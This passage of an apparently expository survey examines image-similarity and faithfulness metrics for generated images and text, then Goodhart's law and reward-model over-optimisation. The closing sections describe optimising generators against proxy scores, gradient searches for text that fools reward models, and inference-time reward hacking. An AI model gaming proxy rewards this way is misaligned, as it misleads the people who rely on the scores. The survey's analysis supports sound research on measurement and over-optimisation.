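| SigLIP2, whole image | 0.369 | 0.557 | 0.954 |
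| DreamSim | 0.421 | 0.599 | 0.873 |
| MaSC | 0.471 | 0.611 | 0.992 |

DINO put the pairs in the wrong order about 15% of the time, a poor result for such an easy test, since two objects picked at random will often be quite different. Same-object pairs had a mean DINO score of 0.495 (standard deviation 0.201), while different-object pairs had a mean of 0.245 (standard deviation 0.141), which means that many same-object pairs scored below the different-object average. Changing an object's surroundings could apparently lower the DINO score as much as changing the object itself.

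DINO beat CLIP-I here, which gives some support to Ruiz and colleagues' preference for it. The newer encoder also made a large difference, unlike in the comparison with human ratings. Switching to DINOv3 cut errors from 15.2% to 5.8%, while masked matching cut SigLIP2's errors from 4.6% to 0.8%. Bartkowiak and colleagues conclude that how patches are combined matters at least as much as the choice of encoder. The results on photographs suggest that both matter.

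DINOv3 did well on the photographs but worst on the rank correlation, probably in part because the two tests measure different things. The photograph test measures whether two images show the same object. The annotators judged how closely a generated subject resembled the original, and gave partial credit for a terrier with the right colours but the wrong face. An evaluator should decide whether "preserved" means the same object or a close resemblance before choosing a metric.

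### The best score goes to a copy

MaSC masks the background, but like CLIP-I and DINO, it still gives a perfect score to a generator that returns the reference photograph unchanged, even if the user asked for a picture of her dog on a beach.

Generators can score higher than real photographs of the subject without copying a reference image exactly. On Ruiz and colleagues' subjects, Peng and colleagues measured an average DINO score of 0.846 for IP-Adapter-Plus. Ruiz and colleagues had found an average of 0.774 between different real photographs of the same subject, which they regarded as the upper limit. The two teams used different versions of DINO, so the comparison is slightly rough, but CLIP-I shows the same pattern, with 0.902 for IP-Adapter-Plus and 0.885 for real photographs.

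Two photographs of the same dog usually differ in pose and surroundings. If a generated image is more similar to the reference photographs than they are to each other, it has probably copied some of the pose or surroundings as well as the dog. In Peng and colleagues' own test, people rated IP-Adapter-Plus best of the seven methods at preserving the subject and worst at following the prompt. An evaluator who saw only the DINO score would miss how poorly it followed the prompt.

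### Scoring against views the generator never saw

*Beyond Copy-Paste* studies this problem in video by comparing seven generators that accept reference images of a subject. It first uses the conventional method, in which each model generates a video freely and is scored on how similar the subject is to the reference image. It then introduces two tests that compare the subject with real footage or rendered views that the model hadn't received as references.

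In the recovery test, the references are product photographs from an online shop, and the target is a real video of the product in use, such as a backpack being opened. The researchers encode the video and mix it with noise, using weights of 0.028 for the video and 0.972 for the noise. The model has to reconstruct the video from this mixture and the photographs. The little that remains of the video guides the scene, but most of the detail about the backpack has to come from the photographs.

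The viewpoint test uses scanned 3D objects. Software shifts one view of the object to a new camera angle, which leaves holes where surfaces were hidden. The model must fill the holes using three reference images from other angles. In both tests, the score is the similarity between the subject in the output and the subject in the held-out target.

The researchers also ran each test with references taken from the target itself, so that the model could copy the answer. They call the resulting improvement the copying gain. Each score in the table is the average of DINOv2 similarity and similarity from a second encoder, GME.

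| Model | Conventional score | Recovery | Viewpoint | Copying gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VACE-14B | 0.739 | 0.762 | 0.816 | 0.104 |
| SkyReels-A2-14B | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.819 | 0.086 |
| Kaleido-14B | 0.694 | 0.739 | 0.805 | 0.066 |
| Phantom-1.3B | 0.685 | 0.764 | 0.846 | 0.065 |
| VACE-1.3B | 0.666 | 0.720 | 0.821 | 0.065 |
| MAGREF-14B | 0.644 | 0.745 | 0.806 | 0.062 |
| Phantom-14B | 0.633 | 0.784 | 0.849 | 0.053 |

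VACE-14B had the highest conventional score and Phantom-14B the lowest, but Phantom-14B scored highest on both held-out tests. VACE-14B again scored highest when the references came from the target.

Conventional scores correlated at 0.91 with the copying gain, and the correlation stays about as high without VACE-14B, the most extreme case. The copying gain also had a rank correlation of 0.85 with scores from a separate benchmark, OpenS2V-Nexus, which likewise compares free generations with their references. Models with high conventional scores therefore tend to be good at using a reference that already shows the answer.

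When SkyReels-A2 was given the final view of the viewpoint test as its reference, its video's similarity to the target fell from 0.845 to 0.823 partway through the camera movement, then rose to 0.870 at the end. It reproduced the object well at the reference angle but less well at the angles before it.

The researchers think that training data explains much of the difference. Phantom was trained on references and targets from different videos of the same subject, so it had to learn how a subject looks in a new setting. VACE and SkyReels-A2 were trained on references cut from the target clips, which makes copying a good strategy. This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in other ways too, and nobody has tested it by retraining one of them.

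Avoiding a copy of the reference image is not always desirable. Phantom-14B still tended to turn the object to a new angle when the prompt described exactly what the reference showed. This lowers the conventional score even if the subject is intact.

#### How strong is the human evidence?

The study also collected 2,000 human comparisons of video pairs, 400 for each testing method. The rank correlation between the models' scores and human preference was 0.14 for the conventional method and between 0.82 and 0.91 for the held-out tests.

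Seven models are too few to measure a rank correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.14 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.69 to 0.81, and a correlation of 0.82 has one of about 0.18 to 0.97. These intervals overlap, so the conventional method could be considerably better than it looks here, and the held-out tests considerably worse. Four high correlations from the held-out tests are stronger evidence than one, but they all come from the same seven models. The correlation of 0.91 with the copying gain has an interval of about 0.50 to 0.99, which is well above zero.

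The raters also answered different questions. For the conventional videos, they judged overall quality as well as subject preservation, and if two videos were otherwise comparable, they were instructed to prefer the one with fewer unnatural signs of copying. Even a perfect measure of subject preservation could differ from those ratings. For the held-out tests, the raters saw the same target that was used to compute the score and judged only whether the subject matched it. Some of the gap between 0.14 and 0.82 may come from this difference in instructions.

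The evidence about what the conventional score rewards is therefore stronger than the evidence about how badly it matches human judgment. In this study, changing the task and the comparison image altered the ranking of the models far more than changing the encoder did. Both methods used DINOv2 and GME, and CLIP gave similar rankings in the held-out tests, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 1.00 between the two sets of scores. The conventional method already cropped the videos to the subject, and this didn't prevent the problem.

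Running the recovery and viewpoint tests is harder than computing a DINO score because they require a held-out target for every subject and access to the model's denoising steps, which companies with closed models don't provide. The researchers tested the approach only on short, low-resolution videos and haven't validated it on still images.

### Metrics built to recognise individuals

Even when there is no copying, a general-purpose encoder may not capture what distinguishes one animal from another. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a beagle with a distinctive spot on its head. Two generators produced ordinary beagles without the spot, but CLIP similarity was still high.

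Their alternative ranks a gallery of real photographs by similarity to the generated image. The gallery contains look-alikes, such as ten zebras with about ten photographs each, and none of the photographs were available to the generator. If the generated zebra has the right stripes, photographs of the right zebra should rank first. The score is mean average precision, which is 1 when all of those photographs rank above the photographs of other zebras. A random order would score about 0.14 with a gallery of this size.

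Kilrain and colleagues first tested the encoders on real photographs of cows, zebras, tigers, giraffes and leopards. CLIP and DINOv2 gave high average similarities, 0.925 and 0.843, but often failed to distinguish individual animals, with search scores of only 0.485 and 0.516. MiewID, an encoder trained to identify individual animals, had a lower average similarity of 0.647 but a much higher search score of 0.803.

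Images from seven personalisation methods had an average search score of about 0.35 with MiewID as the encoder. This points to a substantial loss of identity, although an encoder trained on real animals may also be less accurate on generated ones. The search doesn't solve the copying problem, since Kilrain and colleagues found that pasted subjects could get almost perfect scores. They advise evaluators to check prompt following as well.

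An encoder like MiewID works only for the kinds of subject it was trained on. In *ID-Sim*, Chae, Kolkin and colleagues trained a more general one by adapting DINOv3. Each of their 10,000 training examples has three images: an object, the same object in another context, and a similar but different object. Some of the images are edited to change either the surroundings or the object itself. The encoder learns directly that an object remains the same when its background changes, which is the half of the task that DINO's training leaves out.

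Chae and colleagues then tested what affects the score, much as Borsboom and colleagues would recommend. They varied the identity, background, viewpoint and lighting of 100 objects by controlled amounts. ID-Sim responded most strongly to changes of identity and only weakly to the others. It was slightly more sensitive than DINOv3 to lighting, but less sensitive to background. CLIP was among the metrics that responded least to identity.

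ID-Sim's rank correlation with the human ratings in DreamBench++ was 0.697. Chae and colleagues consider those ratings noisy, because few people judged each image, so they collected new judgments of whether two images show the same object. On this harder set, which contains many near-identical objects, ID-Sim's average precision was 0.41, higher than that of the other similarity metrics they tried but still far from reliable.

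ID-Sim also depends on a particular definition of identity. Chae and colleagues count two factory-identical screwdrivers as the same object, but a chair before and after repainting as two different ones. This definition suits a user who wants her terrier unchanged on a beach, but not one who wants the same terrier with purple fur. A fifth of the prompts in Ruiz and colleagues' protocol ask for some change to the subject's own properties. For those prompts, a faithful image should look less like the reference, so a lower similarity may be correct.

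## Can text embeddings tell faithful text from unfaithful text?

Some evaluators encode a source and a summary or answer based on it as vectors, and judge the output faithful if the two vectors are close. *Reference and Document Aware Semantic Evaluation Methods for Korean Language Summarization* (2020) describes an early example, which averages a summary's similarity to a human-written reference summary and its similarity to the source document. Unfaithful statements are often called hallucinations, and Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, list embedding-based methods as one of five families of detection techniques.

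### Same topic, different claim

A news article says that the American activist Phyllis Schlafly has died "aged 92", and a machine-written summary says that she died at 87. The summary contradicts the article, but its embedding should still lie close to the article's because both are about the same person and event.

BERTScore compares individual tokens, but it can miss the error too. As an invented example, suppose 11 of the summary's 12 words match a word in the article with a cosine of 0.95, and "87" matches "92" at 0.80 because both are ages in similar sentences. Precision is then (11 × 0.95 + 0.80)/12 = 0.94, compared with 0.95 if the age were right. A faithful paraphrase whose words match at 0.90 on average would score lower than the false summary. Averaging limits how much one wrong word can lower the score, and this maximum drop shrinks as the summary gets longer.

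Support can also go in only one direction. "A terrier is on the lawn" supports "a dog is on the lawn", but the second sentence doesn't support the first. Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so it can't represent this difference. BERTScore's precision can change when you swap the two texts, but nothing in its formula ties that change to support.

In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) tested the effect of negation on a larger scale. They had language models write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses from the abstracts of the underlying studies, then repeated the task with the claims in the abstracts negated. A panel of three models, one of which had also written some of the conclusions, graded each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one. When the abstracts were negated, Gemini Flash 2.5's average grade fell from 3.16 to 1.01, but its BERTScore against the published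 conclusions fell only from 0.855 to 0.845, a change no larger than the standard errors. For five of the other six models, BERTScore rose slightly.

This result shows that BERTScore can change very little when a text contradicts the one it is compared with. It isn't a direct test of faithfulness to a source, though, because the false conclusions were arguably faithful to the altered abstracts. *FactSim* (2026) has a related toy example, in which BERTScore gives the wrong pairs of sentences higher similarity scores because of negation and sentence structure.

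### Results on human-labelled text

*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 metrics on 11 datasets of texts that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with a source. The table gives the AUC for three of the metrics, which is the chance that a consistent text scores higher than an inconsistent one. Word overlap counts shared words, and the entailment metric uses a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

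| Dataset | BERTScore | Word overlap | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 0.879 | 0.864 | 0.826 |
| FRANK (news summaries) | 0.843 | 0.761 | 0.894 |
| PAWS (sentences with swapped words) | 0.775 | 0.511 | 0.864 |
| FEVER (claims about Wikipedia) | 0.633 | 0.518 | 0.932 |
| VitaminC (claims about edited facts) | 0.625 | 0.614 | 0.883 |
| QAGS-XSum (news summaries) | 0.495 | 0.511 | 0.838 |
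| Average of nine datasets, without FEVER and VitaminC | 0.714 | 0.638 | 0.815 |

BERTScore had the highest AUC of any single metric on BEGIN, but counting shared words worked almost as well. Honovich and colleagues found that BEGIN's inconsistent replies share far fewer words with their sources than its consistent ones, which is unusual among the datasets. On QAGS-XSum, BERTScore did no better than guessing.

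PAWS shows that BERTScore captures more than shared vocabulary. One PAWS sentence pair swaps the producer and the drummer on a set of recordings. Word-overlap metrics can hardly detect such swaps, but BERTScore often can, because each token's vector depends on the words around it.

Later results are also mixed. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) finds that word overlap tracks human ratings of factuality better than BERTScore does, and attributes this to repeated names and places. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) compares metrics with human ratings of whether rewritten legal sentences keep their meaning. BERTScore had the second-highest correlation with the ratings, but its scores were higher than the human ratings in 82% of cases. This may be partly because BERTScore's values fall in a narrow, high range, but anyone who read them as human ratings would accept too many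 bad rewrites.

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that similarity metrics perform closer to other methods when they compare a summary with its source document. So some of their weakness comes from the choice of comparison text.

### From swapped answers to plausible errors

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, studied systems that retrieve documents and answer questions from them. His detector averages three scores, each higher when an answer looks less well supported:

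- one minus the highest cosine between the answer and a retrieved document;
- one minus the entailment probability of the answer's least supported sentence;
- the share of the answer's words with no similar word in the documents.

To set the threshold, he scored several hundred hallucinated answers and chose the value that about 95% of them exceeded. He then counted how many faithful answers also exceeded it.

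| Test set | Source of the errors | Errors caught | Faithful texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, told to write wrong answers | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | several models' own mistakes | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3's own mistakes in biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

At this threshold, the ensemble was no better than random on HaluEval and only slightly better on RAGTruth. Flagging 95% of all answers at random would catch 95% of the errors and wrongly flag 95% of the faithful answers. Embedding cosine alone also flagged every faithful answer on HaluEval, even with a larger encoder from OpenAI. Relaxing the threshold to catch about 81% of the errors still left 90% of the faithful answers flagged.

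GPT-4o-mini, asked simply whether each HaluEval answer was faithful to its document, wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful answers (11% according to an appendix) and caught 67% of the errors. The ensemble wrongly flagged 100%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because its threshold was set to catch more of the errors. Sinha estimates that if the threshold were set to catch 67%, the ensemble would still flag about 78% of faithful answers. GPT-4o-mini therefore does much better on HaluEval even at the same catch rate, but Sinha didn't test it on RAGTruth or WikiBio.

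The smaller test sets give much weaker evidence. About 92% of the WikiBio texts contain hallucinations, which leaves at most about 19 faithful ones among 238. Even if Sinha tested all 19, the true value behind the 50% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The detector's 91.6% accuracy on WikiBio is also weak evidence, because flagging every text would do about as well. The RAGTruth figure comes from 65 faithful answers and has a confidence interval of 77% to 94.5%.

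In Sinha's results, hallucinations score higher on average than faithful texts on both datasets, at 0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio and 0.332 against 0.302 on HaluEval. The gap is smaller on HaluEval but runs in the same direction, which contradicts Sinha's further claim that hallucinations score higher only on WikiBio.

He uses the supposed reversal to argue that GPT-3 made crude errors that embeddings can detect, whereas newer models make plausible ones that embeddings miss. *HaluEval* is poor evidence for this because its errors are deliberate. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) instructed ChatGPT to write plausible but wrong answers, such as "U.S. Highway 70" where the document says Highway 60. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question, then picked the more convincing one. Errors chosen this way could be harder to detect than the mistakes ChatGPT makes when asked for a correct answer.

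The detector worked on easy artificial errors but failed on difficult ones, so the difference between artificial and real errors does not fully explain its results. The evidence on spontaneous errors also comes from fewer than a hundred faithful texts. Still, the original validation failed to transfer. Swapping answers between questions changes both the details of an answer and whether the document supports it, so a score that responds only to the change in details can pass the test perfectly. Replacing Highway 60 with Highway 70 changes whether the document supports the answer and little else. An evaluator needs errors like this to find out whether a score measures faithfulness, and a sample of spontaneous errors to find out how well it will work in use.

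### A larger study with a different result

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, also used HaluEval's questions, with 10,000 answers split about evenly between right and wrong. They computed each answer's BERTScore against the source text and chose the threshold that best fitted the labels. That threshold classified 76% of the answers correctly, compared with 66% for a GPT-4o-mini judge.

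This result conflicts with Sinha's claim that embeddings cannot detect the errors in HaluEval. The two studies used different scores, and Sinha required the score to catch 95% of errors, which is a much stricter test than using the best overall threshold. Kulkarni and colleagues also chose their threshold on the test labels, which slightly inflates BERTScore's measured performance.

Length could also explain some of BERTScore's success. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, including on HaluEval, and that length alone can detect hallucinations about as well as some sophisticated methods. Li and colleagues' instructions allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one. Extra words with no close match in the source would lower BERTScore's precision, even if they were true. Comparing right and wrong answers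 of equal length would test this explanation.

BERTScore did worse on dialogue. With the best threshold for each of BEGIN's three parts, it labelled all but five of roughly 10,000 replies as hallucinated. That still gave respectable results on two parts, where over 80% of replies were hallucinated. On the third, which is based on conversations about Wikipedia articles, it did no better than chance. Yet BERTScore was the best single metric in *TRUE* on an earlier version of BEGIN, also based on conversations about Wikipedia. The studies used different replies and statistics, but the contrast suggests that a good result on one dataset may not hold on a similar one.

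The judge had an average F1 of 0.74 across HaluEval and BEGIN, compared with 0.66 for BERTScore. Kulkarni and colleagues consider the judge the most reliable of the metrics they tested, though BERTScore beat it on two of the five datasets.

### Do entailment models and language-model judges do better?

Entailment models learn from examples in which two similar sentences contradict each other, which weakens Sinha's argument that entailment scores fail along with embeddings because both measure similarity. In his study, a stronger entailment ensemble reduced false alarms on HaluEval from 100% to 57%. That rate is still too high for most uses, but the drop suggests that the weaker entailment model was part of the problem. Entailment also outperformed BERTScore on most of the datasets in *TRUE*.

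Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested whether metrics can order answers by how wrong they are. They took 100 correct answers and had a language model produce five versions of each, from a faithful paraphrase to one with many false details. A perfect metric's scores would fall as the level of error rose, giving a Kendall's tau of −1. Methods that split an answer into separate claims and check each one for entailment reached −0.94 to −0.96, while six language models asked to judge the whole answer reached −0.70 to −0.86. Checking claims separately prevents the correct parts of an answer from masking a single error, such as a wrong age.

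The judges in that study were fairly small, older models, and the errors were again artificial. Gharsallah and colleagues cite earlier work that found that model-written errors differ systematically from human-written ones. They compared their errors with an expert's on 20 questions, and two evaluators mostly rated the versions as equally good. However, because the errors were deliberate, the ranking of methods could change on spontaneous ones.

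Entailment metrics and LLM judges also have problems. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that the scores from some metrics, including an entailment-based one, changed more when a summary was harmlessly reworded than when its errors were corrected. A GPT-4o-mini judge was the most robust, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. It rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source was accurate, and in 3.1% when the source contradicted what the model was likely to know. The judge may therefore mark down a faithful summary for repeating a mistake in the source.

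Embeddings can still help with part of the task. *LongDocFACTScore* (2023) uses sentence embeddings to find the passages of a long document most similar to each sentence of a summary, then uses another metric to score the sentence against those passages. Similarity of topic is enough for the search. It would find the sentence about Schlafly's death, and the other metric would have to check the age.

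### Agreement among several answers

Embeddings can also help detect hallucinations when there is no source to compare against. If a model's answers to the same question differ each time, they are probably guesses. Li and colleagues used this idea to find questions likely to cause hallucinations. They compared three ChatGPT answers to each question using BERTScore and kept the 5,000 questions whose answers were least similar to one another.

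Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, sample ten answers to a question and embed each one together with the question. They then give every pair of answers, with embeddings a and b, a weight:

w = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

For vectors of unit length, this equals exp(−(1 − cos(a, b)) / σ²). With σ = 0.1, the best-performing setting, a cosine of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.37 and a cosine of 0.95 gives 0.007, so only nearly identical answers count as agreeing. The method treats the weights as a network and calculates its entropy, a measure of how scattered the answers are. The entropy formula gives about 1.30 for ten identical answers and about 2.30 for ten unrelated ones.

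Across six 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and five sets of questions, this entropy distinguished right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.793, the highest of the methods tested. In head-to-head comparisons, it roughly tied with semantic entropy, an older method that uses an entailment model to decide which answers agree.

These results don't show that embeddings can judge faithfulness to a source, because Sankalpana and colleagues measured whether answers were correct and withheld the source passages for four of the five question sets. Agreement also can't expose an error the model makes every time. If the model misreads the Schlafly article and answers "87" ten times, the entropy is as low as it can be. A developer who wants to use agreement to check answers against retrieved documents would need to test it with the documents supplied and count how often the model repeats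 the same unsupported answer.

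## Why does selecting for a high score weaken its link to faithfulness?

Most reported correlations between these scores and faithfulness come from outputs that nobody had selected by score. But a user might generate a hundred images of a purple dog and keep the one with the highest CLIPScore, or a developer might train a generator to raise its average CLIPScore. Both uses change the set of outputs being judged, and the reported correlation may not hold for the new set.

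Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart said that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version leaves open how quickly the measure gets worse and whether aiming at it still does some good.

### Four mechanisms

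Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a score is imperfect, because selecting for a high score selects for lucky errors as well as faithfulness. Out of a hundred images of a purple dog, the one with the highest CLIPScore is probably more faithful than average, but it has probably also been lucky, perhaps because its background happens to suit the encoder.

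Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches outputs unlike those on which anyone observed the relationship between score and faithfulness. If the prompt asks for a purple dog, more purple in an ordinary image may usually mean that the dog is purple, but in images with even more purple, the grass and sky are purple too. The relationship may always have been curved but looked straight over the range people had tested. Alternatively, something different may produce the high scores beyond a certain point, such as the words of the prompt painted across the picture. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate.

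Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the score and faithfulness. For example, sharpness can predict how well an image matches its prompt because better generators tend to improve at both. But a developer who adds a sharpening filter makes the image sharper, and may raise its score, without changing what it shows.

In adversarial Goodhart, another party with different goals optimises for the score. If a leaderboard ranks generators by CLIPScore, a company that wants first place can train its generator on CLIPScore, whether or not this helps the generator follow prompts. This can happen even if the leaderboard's organisers don't optimise anything themselves.

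### The mildest case

Regressional Goodhart is simple enough to calculate. Put the score s and faithfulness f on standard scales, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation r. Then

f = r × s + e

where e is everything about faithfulness that the score misses. It averages zero and is independent of s, so choosing an output by its score does nothing to e. An output with score s therefore has an expected faithfulness of rs.

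If a user generates n images and keeps the one with the highest score, its expected score is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. This is 1.54 for 10 images, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If the correlation between score and faithfulness is r = 0.5, the image's expected faithfulness is 0.77, 1.25 and 1.62 respectively.

The rise in the score is twice as large as the actual improvement in the images. The same problem occurs in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Economists call this the winner's curse. The highest-scoring of 1,000 images is still more faithful, on average, than the highest-scoring of 100, but the user has to generate ten times as many images to gain another 0.37 standard deviations.

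### From exaggeration to decline

This calculation assumes that the relationship between score and faithfulness is the same at every score. A small exception is enough to reverse the result. Suppose one image in 1,000 has the prompt written across a picture of something else. Its score is 5 standard deviations above average, and its faithfulness is 1 standard deviation below average. The other images follow the normal model with r = 0.5.

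| Images per prompt | Score, normal model | Faithfulness, normal model | Score, with rare flaw | Faithfulness, with rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.57 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.74 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 4.35 | −0.04 |

With 1,000 images to choose from, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the flaw, and a flawed image almost always gets the highest score. When that happens, the user ends up with an image no more faithful than a random one, despite its high score. The flaw lowers the correlation over all images only from 0.50 to 0.49, which is too small a change for an ordinary validation study to detect.

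*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about language models, attributing over-optimisation mainly to proxies being inaccurate among high-reward outputs. A proxy with this fault can look acceptable under light optimisation but fail badly when optimised more heavily.

#### Heavy-tailed errors

How bad the decline gets depends partly on how often large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as the sum of true utility and an independent error. They prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the utility's, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns average utility to its level without selection. This happens because extreme scores become more likely to come from large errors than from high utility.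 They also prove that average utility keeps rising if the error is light-tailed and utility has no upper limit.

The outcome can be worse when the error depends on the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, so selecting for a high score drives the goal to its minimum.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic version of the problem. A cosine can't exceed 1, but photographs average about 0.31 against their own captions, so the bound still allows errors much larger than the differences between ordinary images. The written prompt in the table is an example of an error within this bound.

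#### Unfamiliar outputs

An evaluator validates a metric on particular images, usually from particular generators, but optimising for that metric then produces different images. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy on benchmark outputs may be misleading if those outputs differ substantially from those of the model being trained.

Faithfulness also has a ceiling, which the normal model doesn't include. Once an image shows a purple dog lying across a flower bed and contradicts nothing in the prompt, it can't match the prompt any better. The cosine can still rise, but only for reasons other than faithfulness.

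Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, found that the highest scores a generator reached varied from prompt to prompt. They argue that training every prompt towards one target pushes some images past the highest score an acceptable image can have. However, the loss they criticise subtracts the score from a constant target, so changing the target doesn't affect the gradient. The problem seems to be that nothing stops the training once an image is good enough. When they optimised a generator for CLIP similarity alone, that score rose by 7.3% while two scores trained on human preferences fell by 2.8% and 4.4%.

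#### Gradients

Choosing among samples can exploit only errors the generator happens to make, while gradient-based optimization can find errors that would almost never turn up by chance.

Consider an encoder that reads images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose that a small change to any one of these numbers raises or lowers the score by the same amount. If a developer nudges each number in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the total change is typically √150,528, or about 388, times the effect of one nudge. If the developer instead uses the gradient to nudge each number in the direction that raises the score, all 150,528 effects add up, and the total is about 388 times the typical random change. Choosing the best of a million random patterns gives only about 4.9 times the typical random change.

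Real encoders don't respond equally to every pixel, and the calculation holds only for small changes. A developer who trains a generator also has less freedom than one who edits pixels directly, because the generator can't produce every pattern. A gradient-guided search doesn't always raise the score much, either. Kwa and colleagues searched for word sequences that scored highly on a 7-billion-parameter reward model, a network trained to predict which text people prefer. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and a language model would almost never write it. Images may be easier to exploit, since a developer can change pixels by tiny amounts but has to replace whole words in text.

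### The over-optimisation curve

The best-known measurements of this decline come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against these proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

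To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, which shows how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original. It is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. For the best of n samples,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed the curve

R = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, so it passed a real test.

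The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the divergence is 6.25 and n is about 1,400.

| Samples per prompt | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values the score declines slowly, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The best of 60,000 samples still has 93% of the peak score. Picking the best of 20 images stops well before the peak, though the peak would come sooner for a proxy with a larger b. Reinforcement learning doesn't limit divergence in this way. Gao and colleagues fitted it with a different curve, R = d(a − b log d), and found that it used much more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods.

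The normal model explains the curve's rise but not its peak. The highest of n normal scores grows roughly in proportion to d, so regressional Goodhart alone would give a straight line with a reduced slope. Gao and colleagues attribute the bd² term mainly to extremal Goodhart, and found that b was smoothly lower for larger proxy models.

These results are dated, and they measure how closely one reward model agrees with another. They don't account for any mismatch between the gold model and what people want, and they don't include values of a and b for CLIPScore.

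### What later work has confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that the shape is inevitable. According to their theorem, as n increases in best-of-n selection, the expected true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

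The theorem is too strong as stated, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose that the only faithful images are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and those in the top 0.01%. The chance that the highest-scoring image is faithful is then 40% with one image, 60% with three, 1% with 50 and almost 100% with 100,000. This chance changes direction twice as the number of images grows, but the theorem allows only one change. The theorem's conclusion does hold if true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases, which seems plausible for many metrics but needs checking.

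Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

They derive this by modelling optimisation as a choice among independent normal draws, guided by noisy comparisons. The gain is limited by the cap on divergence when K is small and by the shortage of information when K is large, at which point further optimisation brings no benefit or may do harm. They therefore recommend increasing K in line with log M.

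In their experiments, the gold judge was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and n went up to 8,192. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. It grows slowly, rising only from 2.5 to 3.6 when the amount of data increases 500-fold. Log M itself fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

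The formula is consistent with Gao's decline because it describes the best achievable gain, whereas Gao's curve describes what happens as optimization continues. The formula gives no safe limit for CLIPScore, because CLIP learned from captioned images rather than from comparisons of faithfulness, so M has no value.

Kwa and colleagues question the cause of the decline in Gao's experiment. The two open reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed scores, which suggests light-tailed errors. They prove that such errors cause no decline if they are independent of utility. They conclude that the errors in Gao's experiment probably depended on utility, for instance because the features that inflated the proxy score also made the text worse. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails.

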